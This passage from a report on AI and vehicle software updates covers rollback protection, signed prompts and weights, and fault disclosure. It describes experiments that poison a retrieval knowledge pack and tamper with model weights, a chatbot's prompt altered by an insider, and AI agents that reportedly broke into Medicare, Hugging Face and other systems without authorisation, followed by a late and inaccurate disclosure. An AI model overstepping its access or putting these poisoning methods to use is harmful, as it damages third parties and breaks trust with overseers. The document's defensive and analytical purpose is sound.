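
The developer can get round this by releasing the old software under a new number. Suppose release 41 worked well and release 42 introduced a fault. The developer takes the contents of release 41, labels them release 43, signs them again and sends them out. Cars running release 42 accept the update because 43 is higher, but they still reject the original release 41 if an attacker resends it.

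A support engineer at Toradex, which makes small computers for industrial devices, recommends much the same thing in *Ability to Downgrade with Offline Updates*. The engineer tells a customer that a freshly downloaded bundle containing the old version will "update" a device back to that version. The customer replies that its users still won't be able to downgrade by themselves while they wait for the bundle.

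That wait matters in an emergency, especially if the people who hold the offline keys are asleep. A developer could prepare and sign release 43 before it sends out release 42, then keep it in reserve. But anyone who stole the reserve file could use its valid signature to undo the update. The developer should therefore protect it as carefully as a key, or require the Director's approval as well.

Version checks can also block legitimate updates. In Toradex's *Failed to update Director metadata*, some devices rejected an update because they misidentified it as a rollback attempt. The support engineer suspected that the customer had used the devices for a while and then re-registered them as new. This presumably restarted the server's numbering, while the devices kept the higher numbers from before.

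*Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, from the documentation for Trusted Firmware-M, security software for small processors, describes a different solution. Each release has a separate security counter, which the developer raises only when the release fixes a security flaw. A device can move freely between releases 41 and 42 if they have the same counter, but if release 42 fixes a flaw, its counter is higher and the device won't return to release 41.

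An AI developer using this method would have to decide which behavioural faults count as security flaws. Raising the counter for every repair would stop the developer from quickly returning to an earlier version, but never raising it for behavioural repairs would let an attacker reinstall software that drives past school buses. A sensible rule would be to raise the counter when the old behaviour could seriously hurt someone, but only after a staged rollout has given some evidence that the repair is sound.

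### Prompts, data and weights outside the signed path

A developer may sign its main software carefully but leave its prompts, filter rules and maps unsigned because staff need to change them quickly. An attacker who can edit those files can change how the system behaves without having the signing key.

Cars have a similar problem with settings that a server creates on demand for one vehicle, such as an option that switches on its navigation system. In Uptane, the Image repository can't sign these settings because its keys are offline, so the car has to rely on the Director, and an attacker who takes over the Director could misconfigure the car. Uptane's guidance suggests putting the settings on several servers with separate keys, so that the car can check that the servers agree.

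AI developers could treat prompts the same way. Two separately controlled servers could each hold the approved prompt, and the machines running the model would load it only if the two copies matched. The machines would need to compare the copies only when the prompt changed, so users would not wait longer for answers. But staff would have to update both servers, and a fault in either could delay a correction.

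#### Weight files on Apple's devices

Apple's phones, tablets and computers contain hundreds of small models for tasks such as sorting text messages and suggesting apps. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's system software and devices. They found that 368 had weights readable by anyone with the file. Eleven had a setting that allows software on the device to retrain the model, for example to suit the device's owner. These eleven were copies of three models, which help arrange suggestions, predict interest in widgets and estimate streaming bandwidth.

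The researchers then changed 16 bytes in the suggestion model's weights on a virtual iPhone. The model reversed its decision on seven of eight test inputs and was evenly split on the eighth. A 64-byte change to the widget model reversed its decision on every test input. The researchers found no sign that the device checked the weights when loading them.

Agyemang and colleagues used a jailbroken device, meaning one with its built-in restrictions removed, so their method is not a way to change every iPhone at once. Apple seals the part of the storage that holds these models and checks the seal when the device starts, so restarting the virtual phone restored the original behaviour. An attacker who controlled the startup process might be able to make the change permanent. The researchers assumed that Apple's updates were genuine and did not test its update channel. They tested the models directly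 and did not observe an altered suggestion reaching a user.

They recommend that devices check the hash of each weight file before loading it. This would have caught their changes, but someone who controls the startup process might disable the check too. Retraining on the device also changes the weights, legitimately, so they no longer match the hash the developer signed. The device would then need to verify which program made the change, and keep the original weights in case the retrained model misbehaved.

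The researchers did not report the missing check to Apple because exploiting it requires deep control of the device. They reported three other problems (a crash and two leaks of internal information), and Apple replied that none of them crossed a security boundary.

#### Nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested update delivery more directly. They ran a language model offline on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. The model answered questions by searching a knowledge pack of 950 text passages and writing its reply from the most relevant ones. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, lets a developer update what the system can answer without retraining the model, but it also lets anyone who can replace the pack change the answers.

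The researchers gave the computer nine faulty or malicious packs. A basic checker verified the hashes and accepted a signature from any key on its trusted list. It rejected three packs: one with an unknown signer, one with an altered passage, and one with a search index from a different build.

The basic checker accepted the other six. Four were an older pack, a reissue of the current one, an expired pack and a pack for incompatible search software. The remaining two were signed with a key the publisher had revoked, and one of them falsely named the current key as its signer.

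A stricter checker also examined version numbers, expiry dates, compatibility and revoked keys. It rejected all nine packs and accepted a genuine new one. It took 4.55 milliseconds to check the genuine pack, and the basic checker took 4.53, so speed is no reason to leave out the extra checks.

An early version of the stricter checker accepted a signature from any trusted key but checked only the key named in the manifest for revocation. An attacker with a revoked key could therefore sign a pack with it, name the current key in the manifest, and have the pack accepted. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found this mistake during a review, corrected it and repeated the tests. They did not test whether an attacker could reset the device's stored version number. The expiry check also depends on the device's clock, which may be wrong on a computer that never goes online.

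#### A poisoned update with a valid signature

The researchers then created a harmful pack and signed it with the publisher's current key, as a dishonest employee could. They chose 30 questions that the model had answered correctly and, for each one, wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950.

Both checkers accepted the pack, since it was new and its signature was valid. The model then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave another wrong answer to one. The planted passages closely resembled the questions, so the search ranked them highly, and they filled nearly all the space for evidence. Two further checks, which compared each answer with the passages behind it, stopped only one of the 14 planted answers, because the other 13 matched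 the false passages.

A real attacker might not get this far. The false passages followed a template and made up a noticeable share of the pack, so a careful editor could have spotted them. The experiment also doesn't show how few passages would have been enough. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, whose employer sells software in this field, conclude that publishers need to check the content before signing it. Their results support this, since none of the on-device checks they tried established whether a passage was true.

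### Insiders and the Grok prompt changes

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The new prompt directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that Grok's responses that week included controversial theories about "white genocide" in South Africa.

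xAI said that the change was unauthorised and broke its internal policies, and that it had reversed the change. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had circumvented it.

xAI had blamed a similar change three months earlier. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that described Musk and President Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The repetition suggests that xAI's review process was still not hard to bypass, whatever the company changed after February.

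Signing Grok's weights would not have helped in either case, because neither required changing the weights. Signing the prompt would have helped only if the employee could not sign it alone and the servers refused unsigned prompts. A written rule requiring review of prompt edits offers little protection if staff can edit the live prompt directly.

After the May incident, xAI promised additional checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", as Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* reported. The company also began publishing Grok's prompts and planned a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. These measures are reasonable, but the statement does not explain how the person avoided the earlier review, so outsiders can't judge whether the new checks would prevent a repeat.

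Review also does little to restrain the people who run the company. A critic quoted by Newsday warned that whoever controls such a system can easily manipulate the version of the truth it gives. If the owner wants a political instruction in the prompt, two employees may approve it without breaking any rules.

Harmful changes can also come from well-meaning staff who follow the normal process, as the GPT-4o and CrowdStrike updates did. Restricting who can make changes would not have stopped either update, so developers also need controls on what they release.

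### Which safeguards would have helped

#### Approval by two people

Two-person approval means nobody can release a change alone. The author of a new prompt signs and submits it, a colleague reviews and signs it, and the servers load it only if it has both signatures. Uptane supports a similar rule for cars. For example, a supplier and its quality-assurance team can both be required to sign the same information about a file.

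If xAI's servers had enforced such a rule, a single employee could not have made either of the Grok changes. Two employees working together still could have, and so could an administrator who was able to switch off the rule. A tired reviewer may also approve a change without reading it, particularly if the author describes it as urgent.

The delay may be a few minutes if a reviewer is on call and several hours if not. In the earlier model, each hour of waiting adds *h*/24 of harm per copy. Such a delay would have made little difference to the GPT-4o rollback, but it could matter for a car with failing brakes.

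#### Test results as a condition of release

A developer can also make its release system require test results. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, propose a design in which one component suggests actions and a separate one judges their safety. Engineers can correct many faults by updating only the judging component. A record links each update to the version it replaces, the failures that prompted it, the results of the regression tests and the signature that authorised it. The design also includes staged rollout and protection against rollback attacks.

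The researchers demonstrated this in two small systems. In one, a component wrongly rated 4,927 points in a simulated space as acceptable. Twelve updates corrected all of these ratings, and the component still accepted the 783 points it should. The other system, a simulated medical assistant, at first referred nine of 15 test cases for review. After two updates, it could allow or block all 15 without a referral. These demonstrations show that engineers can run the process, but not how well it would resist a dishonest employee or work in a real hospital.

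Test results would help against the Raspberry Pi's poisoned pack if the tests included some of the 30 affected questions. They might also have caught the Grok changes, since a regression suite for a chatbot on a social network should include political topics. They would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, which had passed its tests.

An insider may also try to falsify test results. The tests should run on a system that whoever wrote the change doesn't control, and that system should sign the results together with the hash of the version it tested. Otherwise someone could test a harmless version and release a different one. Running the full set of tests may take days, so developers may want a smaller set that can run in minutes for urgent stopgaps.

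#### Published prompts and public logs

Publishing prompts lets outsiders examine a company's approved instructions and criticise changes that its own reviewers would accept. When xAI published Grok's prompts, people could read that it should be "extremely skeptical" and not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", as Newsday reported.

Publishing system prompts is less useful against an insider who edits the live prompt and leaves the published one alone. A developer can prevent this by making its servers load the prompt only from the published collection, so that every change appears there first. Publication takes almost no time, but it may help attackers find ways around the instructions, and it doesn't reveal changes to weights or filters.

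A public log can cover all of these. It lists the hash of every released version, and the developer can add entries but can't quietly remove them. A device refuses any update whose hash is missing from the log. Someone with a stolen signing key would then have to list the malicious version in public, where the developer could see that the version wasn't its own. Without a log, the thief could send the version to a few chosen people and perhaps never be caught.

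Arranging the log's hashes in a tree lets a device check one entry among *n* using only about log₂ *n* other hashes, or about 20 for a log with a million entries, instead of downloading the whole log. Independent observers still need to compare their copies, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people. Someone also has to read the entries and react to suspicious ones. Users of a hosted model also need a way to find out whether the server is running the version in the log.

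#### Signed models

If a developer signs the weights it publishes, people can check that a copy from another website is identical to the original. This is useful because some model files can run hidden programs as soon as someone opens them. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point to research in which such files got past the scanners on model-sharing sites, and to file formats that can hold weights but can't run programs. A cautious user would want both a signature and a safe format, because they solve different problems.

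A signature on a model's weights no longer matches once someone trains the model further. That person can sign the new version, but the new signature shows only who made the changes. A signature on the weights also doesn't cover the prompt or the documents the model searches. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found no single standard that covers a knowledge pack's documents, search index, version number, expiry date and revoked keys, so developers currently have to combine several tools.

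Checking the signature on a large model takes longer than checking the one on the Raspberry Pi's small pack, because the device has to read the whole file. Reading a 100-gigabyte model at one gigabyte a second takes 100 seconds. This delay is usually acceptable on a server that checks the model only when loading it.

#### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Where it would have helped | Where it would not | Cost in speed |
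|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval that servers enforce | The Grok changes of February and May 2025 | The GPT-4o update, or two insiders working together | Minutes to hours |
| Test results as a condition of release | The poisoned knowledge pack and possibly Grok, with suitable tests | The GPT-4o update, since no test measured flattery | Minutes to days |
| Published prompts | Grok, if the servers had loaded only published prompts and someone had been watching | Changes to weights or filters | Almost none |
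| Public log of versions | A secret update signed with a stolen key | A harmful update that the developer releases openly | Usually seconds |
| Signatures with version and expiry checks | All nine faulty packs on the Raspberry Pi | The poisoned pack, which had a valid signature | Milliseconds for small files, minutes for very large ones |

Developers also need a way to act before a second person is available. They could let one engineer suspend the service or restore the last approved prompt, but require a second signature for any new wording. An insider could misuse this power to interrupt the service or bring back an old fault, so the system should alert other staff each time someone uses it. But the insider could not give every copy a new instruction, which is what happened to Grok.

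## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and when

A developer that controls its update channel can often correct a fault before anyone outside the company notices it. A silent fix is a correction made without ever telling users or authorities what was wrong. Unannounced updates can also introduce faults. OpenAI later admitted that it had not announced the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so people who noticed that ChatGPT was suddenly full of praise had not been told of a change that might explain it.

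### Reasons to wait and reasons to tell

The best reason to delay disclosure is that a public account may show attackers how to trigger the fault. Anyone whose copy lacks the repair is then in more danger, and there may be many such people. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can turn security updates into attacks, cites earlier research showing that even critical systems can remain unpatched for months or years after a fix is available.

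Early accounts may also be wrong. A false reassurance can lead people to stop looking for damage, and a false alarm can lead them to switch off something useful. On the day Waymo began installing software updates, it assured Austin's school district that they were in place, but its cars kept passing school buses.

People who know about a fault can protect themselves before the repair reaches them. Volvo owners could avoid the brake fault by switching off two driving modes, but only if someone told them. Disclosure also helps people trace harm that has already happened, which a repair can't do. A programmer who learns that a coding assistant wrote insecure code between two dates can check the code from that period.

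Other developers may have the same fault in their systems, because they train on similar data or use the same suppliers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies took unauthorised actions against real organisations during tests. A commentary by Sibenco points out that the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and one of OpenAI's, all arose in the test environment of the same outside firm, Irregular. A company that hears about such a problem early can check its own tests before a similar incident occurs.

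### Reputation and liability

Companies also keep quiet because news of a fault can drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. These are real business concerns, but secrecy on these grounds doesn't make users safer. Asking when the reason for secrecy will end is one way to tell these motives from security concerns. A security reason ends when nearly every vulnerable copy has the repair, while embarrassment and legal risk can last for years.

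It also helps to ask whether an attacker could use the information. Waymo cited trade secrets when it declined to tell California's regulator how many cars had stalled in the San Francisco power cut, but the number would have been little help to anyone trying to attack a car.

Companies sometimes withhold incidents for reasons other than security or money. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and the company decided not to disclose it. OpenAI later explained that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Novelty is a sensible test for a research paper, but the owner of a website would want to be warned of an intrusion even if other websites had suffered the same one. CNA also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents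 only after others had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

### Faults that need an attacker

The security argument for secrecy applies mainly to faults that an attacker has to trigger. Other faults occur without an attacker, such as a robotaxi driving past stopped school buses or a chatbot flattering its users. Publishing these faults adds little danger because readers can't use the information to make them happen more often, so the developer should normally publish as soon as it has a reasonably accurate account.

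The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites on a user's behalf, and found two new security weaknesses. OpenAI says that, under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites. Publishing the details before a fix was ready would have put users at risk.

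Some faults occur by accident but can also be triggered deliberately. A robotaxi that stops for harmless objects may do so many times a day without anyone intending it, and a prankster who knows about the fault can use it to stop the car. In such cases, the developer can describe the behaviour and leave out details that would make it easier to provoke.

### When to publish

A simple model helps to decide when to publish a fault that attackers could use. Suppose the repair is available and some copies already have it. The model uses these quantities:

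- *N* is the number of copies.
- *u* is the share of copies that still lack the repair.
- *a* is the rise, after publication, in the daily probability of an attack on each of those copies.
- *L* is the harm per attack.
- *b* is the daily benefit of telling people, in the same units as *L*.

Staying silent for one more day avoids *a* × *u* × *N* × *L* of harm and gives up *b* of benefit. The developer should therefore publish once

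*a* × *u* × *N* × *L* ≤ *b*.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 copies, *a* is 0.00001, and both *L* and *b* are 1. Publishing before anyone had installed the repair would cause about 10 extra attacks a day. The developer should wait until *u* falls to 10 per cent, when publication would cause one extra attack a day and the benefit would equal the harm. If the number of unrepaired copies halves every week, this takes about 23 days.

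The result depends heavily on guesses. If the true value of *a* is ten times higher, the developer should wait until *u* is 1 per cent, and if it is ten times lower, there is no reason to wait. Following the rule can also mean never publishing. If 15 per cent of the copies never receive the repair, *u* will never fall to 10 per cent, and the owners of those copies will never get a warning. A developer should therefore set a deadline for publication as well.

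The developer can avoid much of this problem by publishing in two steps. Suppose a short warning that explains the danger and how to avoid it provides 80 per cent of the benefit with only 10 per cent of the added risk. By the same rule, the developer should send the warning as soon as *u* is 80 per cent or less. The technical details would provide the other 20 per cent of the benefit and 90 per cent of the risk, so they should wait until *u* is about 2 per cent.

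#### Hosted models and shared weaknesses

When the provider of a hosted model moves all its traffic to a repaired version, *u* drops to zero at once. The provider then no longer needs to stay silent to keep its own users secure, although any customers still on an older version count as unrepaired.

But other companies' models may share the weakness. Suppose their products include 200,000 vulnerable copies, none of which has been repaired. With the same values as before, publication would cause two extra attacks a day, which is more than the benefit of 1. The provider should first tell those companies privately, then publish once half of their copies are safe.

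#### When publication speeds up the repair

The rule assumes that publication doesn't affect how fast people install the repair, but a clear warning may persuade owners to install it sooner. Suppose some attackers already know about the fault, each unrepaired copy has a 0.00001 chance of being attacked each day, and publication doubles that chance.

If the owners of 2 per cent of the remaining unrepaired copies install the repair each day, a million copies will spend a total of 50 million days unrepaired, and about 500 attacks will occur. If publishing on the first day raises the daily installation rate to 6 per cent but doubles the attack rate on unrepaired copies, the total falls to about 17 million days and about 330 attacks occur, which is about 170 fewer. In this version of the model, publication reduces attacks whenever it speeds up installation by a larger factor than it raises the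 attack rate.

### How a patch reveals the fault it closes

Attackers may not need to wait for a public account of a weakness, since they can look for it by comparing the update that fixes it, called a patch, with the previous version. This problem predates today's AI. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of AI agents that reproduce known flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, cites a 2009 conference paper on defending against such comparisons.

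The comparison takes skill because companies usually distribute programs in compiled form, without the names and comments that make source code readable. An attacker has to work out what the program does from the compiled code. *CyberBinGym* tests AI agents on this task, and argues that if agents can automate it, attackers will need much less expertise, effort and time.

There is evidence that AI can exploit published flaws. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of a set of disclosed flaws by itself. GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none of them. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so current models can probably do better. But the experiment did not measure how quickly the agent worked, and an attacker who starts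 from a compiled patch has less to go on than one who starts from a published description. In November 2026, *CyberBinGym* still described the task of working from a patch alone as underexplored. It is therefore uncertain how many days AI saves an attacker, but governments already treat the risk as real. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, ASD (2026), advised online services in August to consider that AI agents might find and exploit weaknesses "at speed and scale".

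If attackers can work out the fault from the patch, keeping the fault secret after releasing the patch protects users less. Suppose the patch alone causes half of the added risk in the earlier example. Publishing the fault then adds only the other half, so the developer can publish when *u* reaches 20 per cent instead of 10. In the extreme case, attackers work out the fault within hours, and keeping it secret only prevents users from learning about it.

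This also makes a staged rollout more dangerous, because the first stage may give attackers a copy of the patch while 99 per cent of the fleet is still vulnerable. A developer can reduce this risk by starting with devices that outsiders can't examine, such as its staff's phones or robotaxis in its depot, and moving through the later stages faster than usual.

AI updates vary in how much they reveal about the faults they fix. Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning may reveal little about the fault, because so many weights change. A system prompt is much easier to read. If a developer adds a line that forbids a model to obey instructions hidden in emails, anyone who sees the line can guess that such instructions used to work. Publishing prompts can therefore help attackers target other products that use the same model without the new line.

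### Coordinated disclosure for AI

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. Someone who finds a fault first tells those who can fix it, and they agree on a date for telling the public. This gives the developer time to fix the fault but stops it from postponing publication indefinitely. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is close to this pattern, since a government team examined the product in cooperation with OpenAI, which later described the weaknesses publicly.

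The disclosure process needs some changes for AI. With ordinary software, the finder of a flaw usually reports it to the company that wrote the faulty code. When a tutoring service built on another company's model gives dangerous advice, the cause may be the service's system prompt or the underlying model. The finder often can't tell which, so both companies need the report. If the model is at fault, its developer should also warn the other businesses that use it.

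A finder also has to provide different evidence, because a model's replies vary by chance and one bad answer may be hard to reproduce. A useful report includes the full conversation, the date and time, the version if known, the number of attempts, and how many of them produced the fault. The provider may have changed a hosted model since the fault occurred, so it needs records of which version was running at the time.

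A few clean tests can't prove that a behavioural fault is gone, so the two sides should agree on a calendar date for disclosure and have a working stopgap in place by then, rather than wait for a finished repair.

#### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of misalignment, its term for model behaviour that conflicts with the intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case. Investigators then assess what happened, what is still unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to make it public.

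Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three disclosure tracks. OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which may require notices to third parties, have no fixed timetable.

The short deadlines are a clear improvement on earlier practice. One of the six reports concerns a model that uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so it could cite the file in an answer, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The public learned of this 11 months later, even though an attacker could have done little with the information. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, according to the same article.

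But the framework has no deadline for the cases that other people most need to know about. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. OpenAI says this incident would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). A thorough investigation may well take months, but the developer can tell the victim on the first day and publish the full explanation later. The framework would be stronger with a separate deadline for each.

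OpenAI acknowledges that the industry has no shared standard for such reports and says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. It also warns that its six reports are individual examples, so they can't show how often its models misbehave.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental agent to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent was an internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The agent first tried unsuccessfully to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June,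 Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

OpenAI later said that the agent had run commands on the portal, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and written files there. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces this description at length. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

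This case combined a fault in the agent, which nobody had told to break in, with a weakness in the portal that any attacker could have used. OpenAI could stop its own agents, but only Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, could repair the portal, and it didn't know about the problem.

OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face breach. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the intrusion.

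#### Whether the delay was justified

The security argument for secrecy doesn't support this delay. A private message would not have taught attackers anything, and every day without one left the portal open to anyone else who found the same weakness.

OpenAI said it had waited because it needed time to investigate and wanted to give the government a full account, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. This reason deserves some weight, since the review covered billions of runs. But after four weeks of investigation, the first account was still inaccurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A short preliminary notice in August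 might have contained the same mistake, but Services Australia could have started checking its own records a month earlier.

OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government's taskforce would consider whether the intrusion was a crime. That is a possible motive for delay, but it does not show that OpenAI waited because of it.

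#### How the notice went astray

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. The message began by announcing "a security vulnerability", and TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* notes that it ended with "Best". OpenAI was reporting that its own model had already used a vulnerability, but the email was much like one an ordinary researcher might have written after noticing a weakness.

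Services Australia's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. The government therefore shares responsibility for the slow response after 10 September. Its systems had also failed to detect the intrusion in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Even so, a phone call to the agency's head of information security would probably have saved several days.

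Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. An agreed publication date would have removed that worry and given both sides a reason to compare their accounts before the announcement.

#### Which incidents deserved a notice

OpenAI's agents had also accessed three other Australian agencies' systems. The company told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day the Medicare news broke in Australia. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives these dates. OpenAI later added a fifth case, involving the fire history service of the New South Wales parks agency.

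According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI had not considered the institute's case serious enough to disclose because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". The data the agents obtained appears to have been public, but the agents had also tried to get past the institute's access controls, and one of them broke into Medicare after failing there. A developer that counts only successful break-ins will miss such warnings.

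OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, went further at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, saying OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He promised immediate notices to affected parties, with regular updates, and said OpenAI was extending its review of past tests back to November 2025. Immediate notices would fill the main gap in the September framework, as long as OpenAI also sends them when an attempted break-in fails.

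### An order of notices

A developer can prepare these notices in advance and fill in the details when a fault appears. The order below assumes that no law sets an earlier deadline.

1. **Affected parties, on the day the developer has good reason to think they are affected.** The developer should phone a named security contact, follow up in writing and make sure someone has read the message. The notice should explain what the system did, which files or accounts it touched, what remains unknown and how to prevent further harm. It should give exact times with their time zone, since the Medicare intrusion fell on 18 June in the United States and 19 June in Australia, and staff could search the wrong day's records. It should also ask the recipient to keep those records, and say when the next update will come. If the affected parties are ordinary users, they mainly need to know how to avoid the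 fault until the repair arrives.

2. **Authorities, within about a day of the first notice.** They need to know how many copies and people the fault affects, how serious it could be, which stopgap is in place and what share of the fleet has the repair. The developer should also name the other organisations it has contacted, so that officials can see whether several incidents have the same cause, and propose a date for the public account.

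3. **Other developers, as soon as they could use the information to check their own systems.** This notice should describe the conditions that produce the fault and include a few test cases. It should name any outside supplier or training method that may have contributed. If attackers could use the details, the recipients should agree to keep them private until the publication date.

4. **The public, at once if the fault occurs by itself and in two steps if an attacker has to trigger it.** The first step is a warning with protective advice, and the technical details follow when most copies are safe. The full account should give the dates and versions involved, the harm the developer knows about, and how people can check whether the fault affected them. It should also explain what the developer changed and how it tested the change, correct any mistakes in earlier notices, and give a date for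 publishing whatever it still leaves out.

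## Reporting duties when a fault has already been fixed

Developers can choose whether to disclose many faults, but the law requires them to report some. The US recall system dates from a time when cars had to be repaired at a garage, so the manufacturer had to announce a defect before most owners could have it fixed. A fleet-wide update can repair every car before the defect is announced, and the manufacturer may then ask what is left to report.

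### The 2021 letter to Tesla

This question led to a dispute over Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Morris (2021), in *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall*, puts the total at 12. In late September, Tesla sent some of its cars an over-the-air update without filing a recall. The update let the cars detect flashing emergency lights in low light, alert the driver and change speed.

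On 12 October 2021, NHTSA told Tesla in a letter that a manufacturer that uses an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect posing "an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety" must also file a recall notice (NHTSA, 2021). The agency published the letter on its website the next day (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices*, 2021).

Morris writes that, in the agency's view, the update should have triggered a recall. In its letter, the agency is more cautious, asking whether Tesla intends to file one and, if not, for its technical or legal reasons. This caution matters because manufacturers constantly send updates that make cars a little better, and the duty applies only when an update deals with a safety defect.

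Two other questions in the letter could help distinguish a repair from an improvement. NHTSA asked which incidents had motivated the update, and whether each crash under investigation would have gone differently if the car had already had it. If a company wrote an update because of particular crashes, and the update would have prevented most of them, it would struggle to describe the change as only an improvement. Tesla had until 1 November to answer, and failing to respond fully could have cost it up to $22,992 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $115 million for a related series of violations.

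In December 2023, Tesla again used an over-the-air update, but this time it filed a recall. The update strengthened Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers in more than two million US cars.

### When the US deadline starts

A manufacturer has five working days to notify the regulator after it "knew or should have known" of a safety defect, according to the Tesla letter. The words "should have known" stop a company from postponing the deadline by never making a formal decision. They also make the starting date harder to identify, because knowledge of a fault usually builds up over weeks.

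Waymo's engineers found the cause of its school-bus fault in October 2025, and on 30 October a company committee decided to send out a hotfix. If Waymo knew of a safety defect by then, its report was due on 6 November. But its Safety Board did not decide on a recall until 2 December, and the regulator received the report on 8 December, according to *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a recall-tracking website's copy of the official record.

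Waymo could answer that on 30 October it knew what its cars were doing but did not yet know whether the risk was unreasonable. The committee began analysing the "comparative safety risk" that day, according to NHTSA's copy of the filing, and the board later considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo may therefore have treated the behaviour as a safety defect only after the board made that comparison.

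Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is useful for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road, but it is a weaker reason for not reporting a particular fault. A car whose brakes occasionally fail has a defect, even if its other features make it safer than the average car. Waymo's argument is more persuasive when a fault is rare and mild, because the law covers only unreasonable risks.

The regulator may also have sped up the decision. On 24 November, a week after the whole fleet had the hotfix, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo about the violations in Austin. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked whether the company had made an appropriate software fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it. The board chose a recall eight days later. Waymo may have been about to do so anyway, but the regulator evidently did not assume it would.

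### How long Waymo took to report

The interval between repair and report can vary widely, as Waymo's filings show. A company can amend its report, and each version carries a new submission date. The latest version of the construction-zone report is dated 2 July 2026, three days after the last car received the repair. But Waymo first reported the fault on 12 June, more than two weeks before the repair was complete, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Such letters record the manufacturer's original report date, so the table uses them wherever possible. The school-bus date comes from the recall-tracking website.

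| Fault | Whole fleet repaired | Safety Board chose to report | Original report | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging a towed truck | 12 January 2024 | 7 February 2024 | 13 February 2024 | 32 days after the repair |
| Hitting a utility pole | 6 June 2024 | 5 June 2024 | 10 June 2024 | 4 days after |
| Hitting gates and chains | 26 December 2024 | 1 May 2025 | 12 May 2025 | 137 days after |
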